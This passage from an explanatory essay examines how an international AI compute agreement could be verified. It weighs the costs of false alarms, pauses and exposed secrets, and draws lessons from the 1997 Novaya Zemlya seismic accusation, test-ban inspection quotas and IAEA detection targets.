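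The prover also has to trust the sealed facility with its most valuable secrets. Cankaya would put one inside each monitored site or build fewer shared ones, while Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified. Zero-knowledge proofs let a prover show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, so they might eventually remove the need for such a facility. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, so 300 checks would take that A100 about 67 hours.

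None of this is ready for a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues describe a design for the recording device and expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The parties would also have to install such devices before a dispute, because recomputation cannot recover traffic that nobody recorded.

### Interrupted work, exposed secrets and ignored alarms

The cost of interrupted computing is the easiest to estimate. Baker and colleagues assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, based on sources from 2023 and 2024. If the verifier pauses the 2,048 accelerators for the 96 hours of one clarification round, the lost computing is worth:

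2,048 × 96 × $2 ≈ $393,000

At $4 an hour the cost would double. Switching off a whole data center with 100,000 accelerators for the same period would cost about $19 million at the lower price.

Stopping a job because of a false alarm can do more harm than the rental price of the computers reflects. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, but a weather forecast that finishes too late is useless. A company whose chatbot goes offline may lose customers as well as computing time. Letting the job continue during the investigation avoids this harm, but it gives a real violator more time.

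An investigation can also expose commercial and military secrets, and this harm is permanent, unlike a computing pause, which ends when the verifier clears the job. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, details of chips, connections and traffic could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even summary reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and better analysis could extract more from stored reports years later.

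Every follow-up should therefore release as little information as possible. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with tests that output only "compliant" or "not compliant". If doubt remains, the parties could let more people see the prover's declarations, starting with the prover's own employees, or allow more output, though even a few extra kilobytes could leak an algorithm. A state might also claim to see a violation just to gain access, which is presumably one reason the test-ban treaty forbids abusive inspection requests.

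Frequent false alarms also make real ones easier to dismiss, as Axelsson warned about intrusion detection. Cankaya notes that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame a genuine detection on a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as deliberate cheating. He recommends testing the system in advance to learn the usual causes of false alarms, and agreeing on a procedure for attributing each case to error or malice. Some cases will probably remain unclear, so the agreement would also need a rule for those.

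### A false accusation in 1997

A false alarm can also damage relations between states. On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the test-ban treaty, instruments detected a small seismic event near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) reports that early analysis did not rule out a location on land and found signals similar to an explosion's. Two days after the event, the CIA issued a classified alert that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon, according to Smith's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (1997). The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and complained in Moscow, and its suspicions became public at the end of August. Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, RFE/RL reported.

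Seismologists concluded that the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea. Richards and Kim (1997) cite as evidence its location well offshore, an aftershock about four hours later, and a balance between two types of seismic wave that differed from that of past explosions. The nearest station in the treaty's network was not working that day, so the wave comparison used data from a Finnish station outside the network. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion. Even then, the CIA's expert panel would not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other explosion.

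Other intelligence had made the mistake more convincing. Pellegrino (2019) notes that US officials had seen activity at the test site resembling what preceded earlier nuclear tests. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments there in August, but found that the seismic event was almost certainly unconnected to them. A second kind of evidence can therefore strengthen a false alarm if it shows only that something suspicious was happening nearby. An AI verifier could make the same mistake if an unusual traffic pattern coincided with a delivery of new accelerators.

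The accusation also hurt the treaty. In *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake*, Keeny warned that the US government's failure to acknowledge the earthquake would cast doubt on whether anyone could verify the treaty. Richards and Kim thought the event showed that the treaty could be verified, because the network had automatically located a magnitude-3.5 earthquake in about an hour. They blamed the way US agencies evaluated and communicated the evidence.

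An AI treaty would have less protection against such an error. More than 10,000 seismographic stations operate worldwide, so scientists outside government could check the accusation against Russia. But only sensors the prover has allowed in can record traffic inside its data center, and their data would probably be secret. A panel of technical experts from several states, with access to the full telemetry, might be the closest substitute for those outside scientists.

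### How much error the parties can accept

The number of inspections a state will allow limits how many alarms the verifier can follow up. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and Soviet leaders saw inspections as a chance to spy. The essay in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

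Seven inspections a year would cover few of the alarms in the earlier 10,000-job example, where the classifier raised 306 false alarms a month, or about 3,700 a year. If the verifier considered only jobs large enough to break the rule, it would still have about 72 false alarms a year and could inspect a tenth of them. Cheaper checks would have to clear the rest. The comparison with 1963 understates the problem in one respect, because a prover could create suspicious traffic on purpose to use up the inspections, whereas no state could control when earthquakes happened. But the 1963 negotiators had nothing like recomputation, which might resolve a case without a visit.

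The IAEA sets explicit targets for both kinds of error, usually quoted as a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed these targets in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

These targets would not work for a traffic classifier. If a nuclear plant balances its accounts once a year, a 5% false-alarm probability means about one false alarm every 20 years. At 5% per job, the data center with 10,000 jobs a month would have 500 false alarms a month. The IAEA can also estimate errors from the known accuracy of its instruments and measure the material again, while a classifier's errors depend on which programs are running and how well an evader disguises them.

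Cochran reports that the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, although a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. He argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The draft treaty could leave even less time, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could reach its limit in seven hours. An agreement would therefore need to specify in advance who can order a pause.

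The harm from a missed training run is much harder to estimate than the harm from a false alarm. Renting the accelerators for a run at the limit would cost only about $1.4 million, but the harm depends on what the resulting model can do. If a lead in AI brings a lasting strategic advantage, one missed run could matter more than years of false alarms. If other states can soon catch up, late detection may still give them useful warning. Cankaya leaves open whether defeating a slowdown would take one covert training run or several.

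Follow-up checks can greatly reduce how harmful a miss must be for monitoring to be worthwhile. In the previous section's example, a miss had to be at least 309 times as bad as a false alarm. If every false alarm led to a pause costing $393,000, a miss would have to do at least about $120 million of harm. If cheap checks cleared all but six of the 306 false alarms each month, that figure would fall to about $2.4 million, not counting the cost of the checks, exposed secrets or diplomatic damage.

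### Directing checks or deciding cases

Baker and colleagues would use classification to support other methods. They consider distinguishing training from inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because developers increasingly use inference to generate training data. Cankaya also thinks broad measures such as total training compute would not be enough to stop covert development. On this view, telemetry should direct closer checks. Similarly, seismic data can justify an inspection request under the test-ban treaty, but inspectors still have to establish what happened.

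A narrower agreement that restricts only development may need less evidence. Baker and colleagues accept that verified classification by cloud providers could then help establish how much compute went into development. Supporters of traffic caps would go further and have equipment enforce a limit automatically.

Sensor readings did help decide compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. But those inspectors were comparing two known missiles. A data-center operator can change a program's traffic, and nobody has established how often a network classifier would be wrong. The existing evidence therefore seems too weak for a classifier's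 alarm alone to support a finding of noncompliance. An automatic cap on traffic needs less proof because it can be applied without judging what the traffic means.

A prover's refusal to cooperate could justify a finding of violation even when the alarm alone could not. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The parties would then only have to show that the prover withheld records or blocked an inspection, which is much easier than showing what kind of workload produced a traffic pattern.
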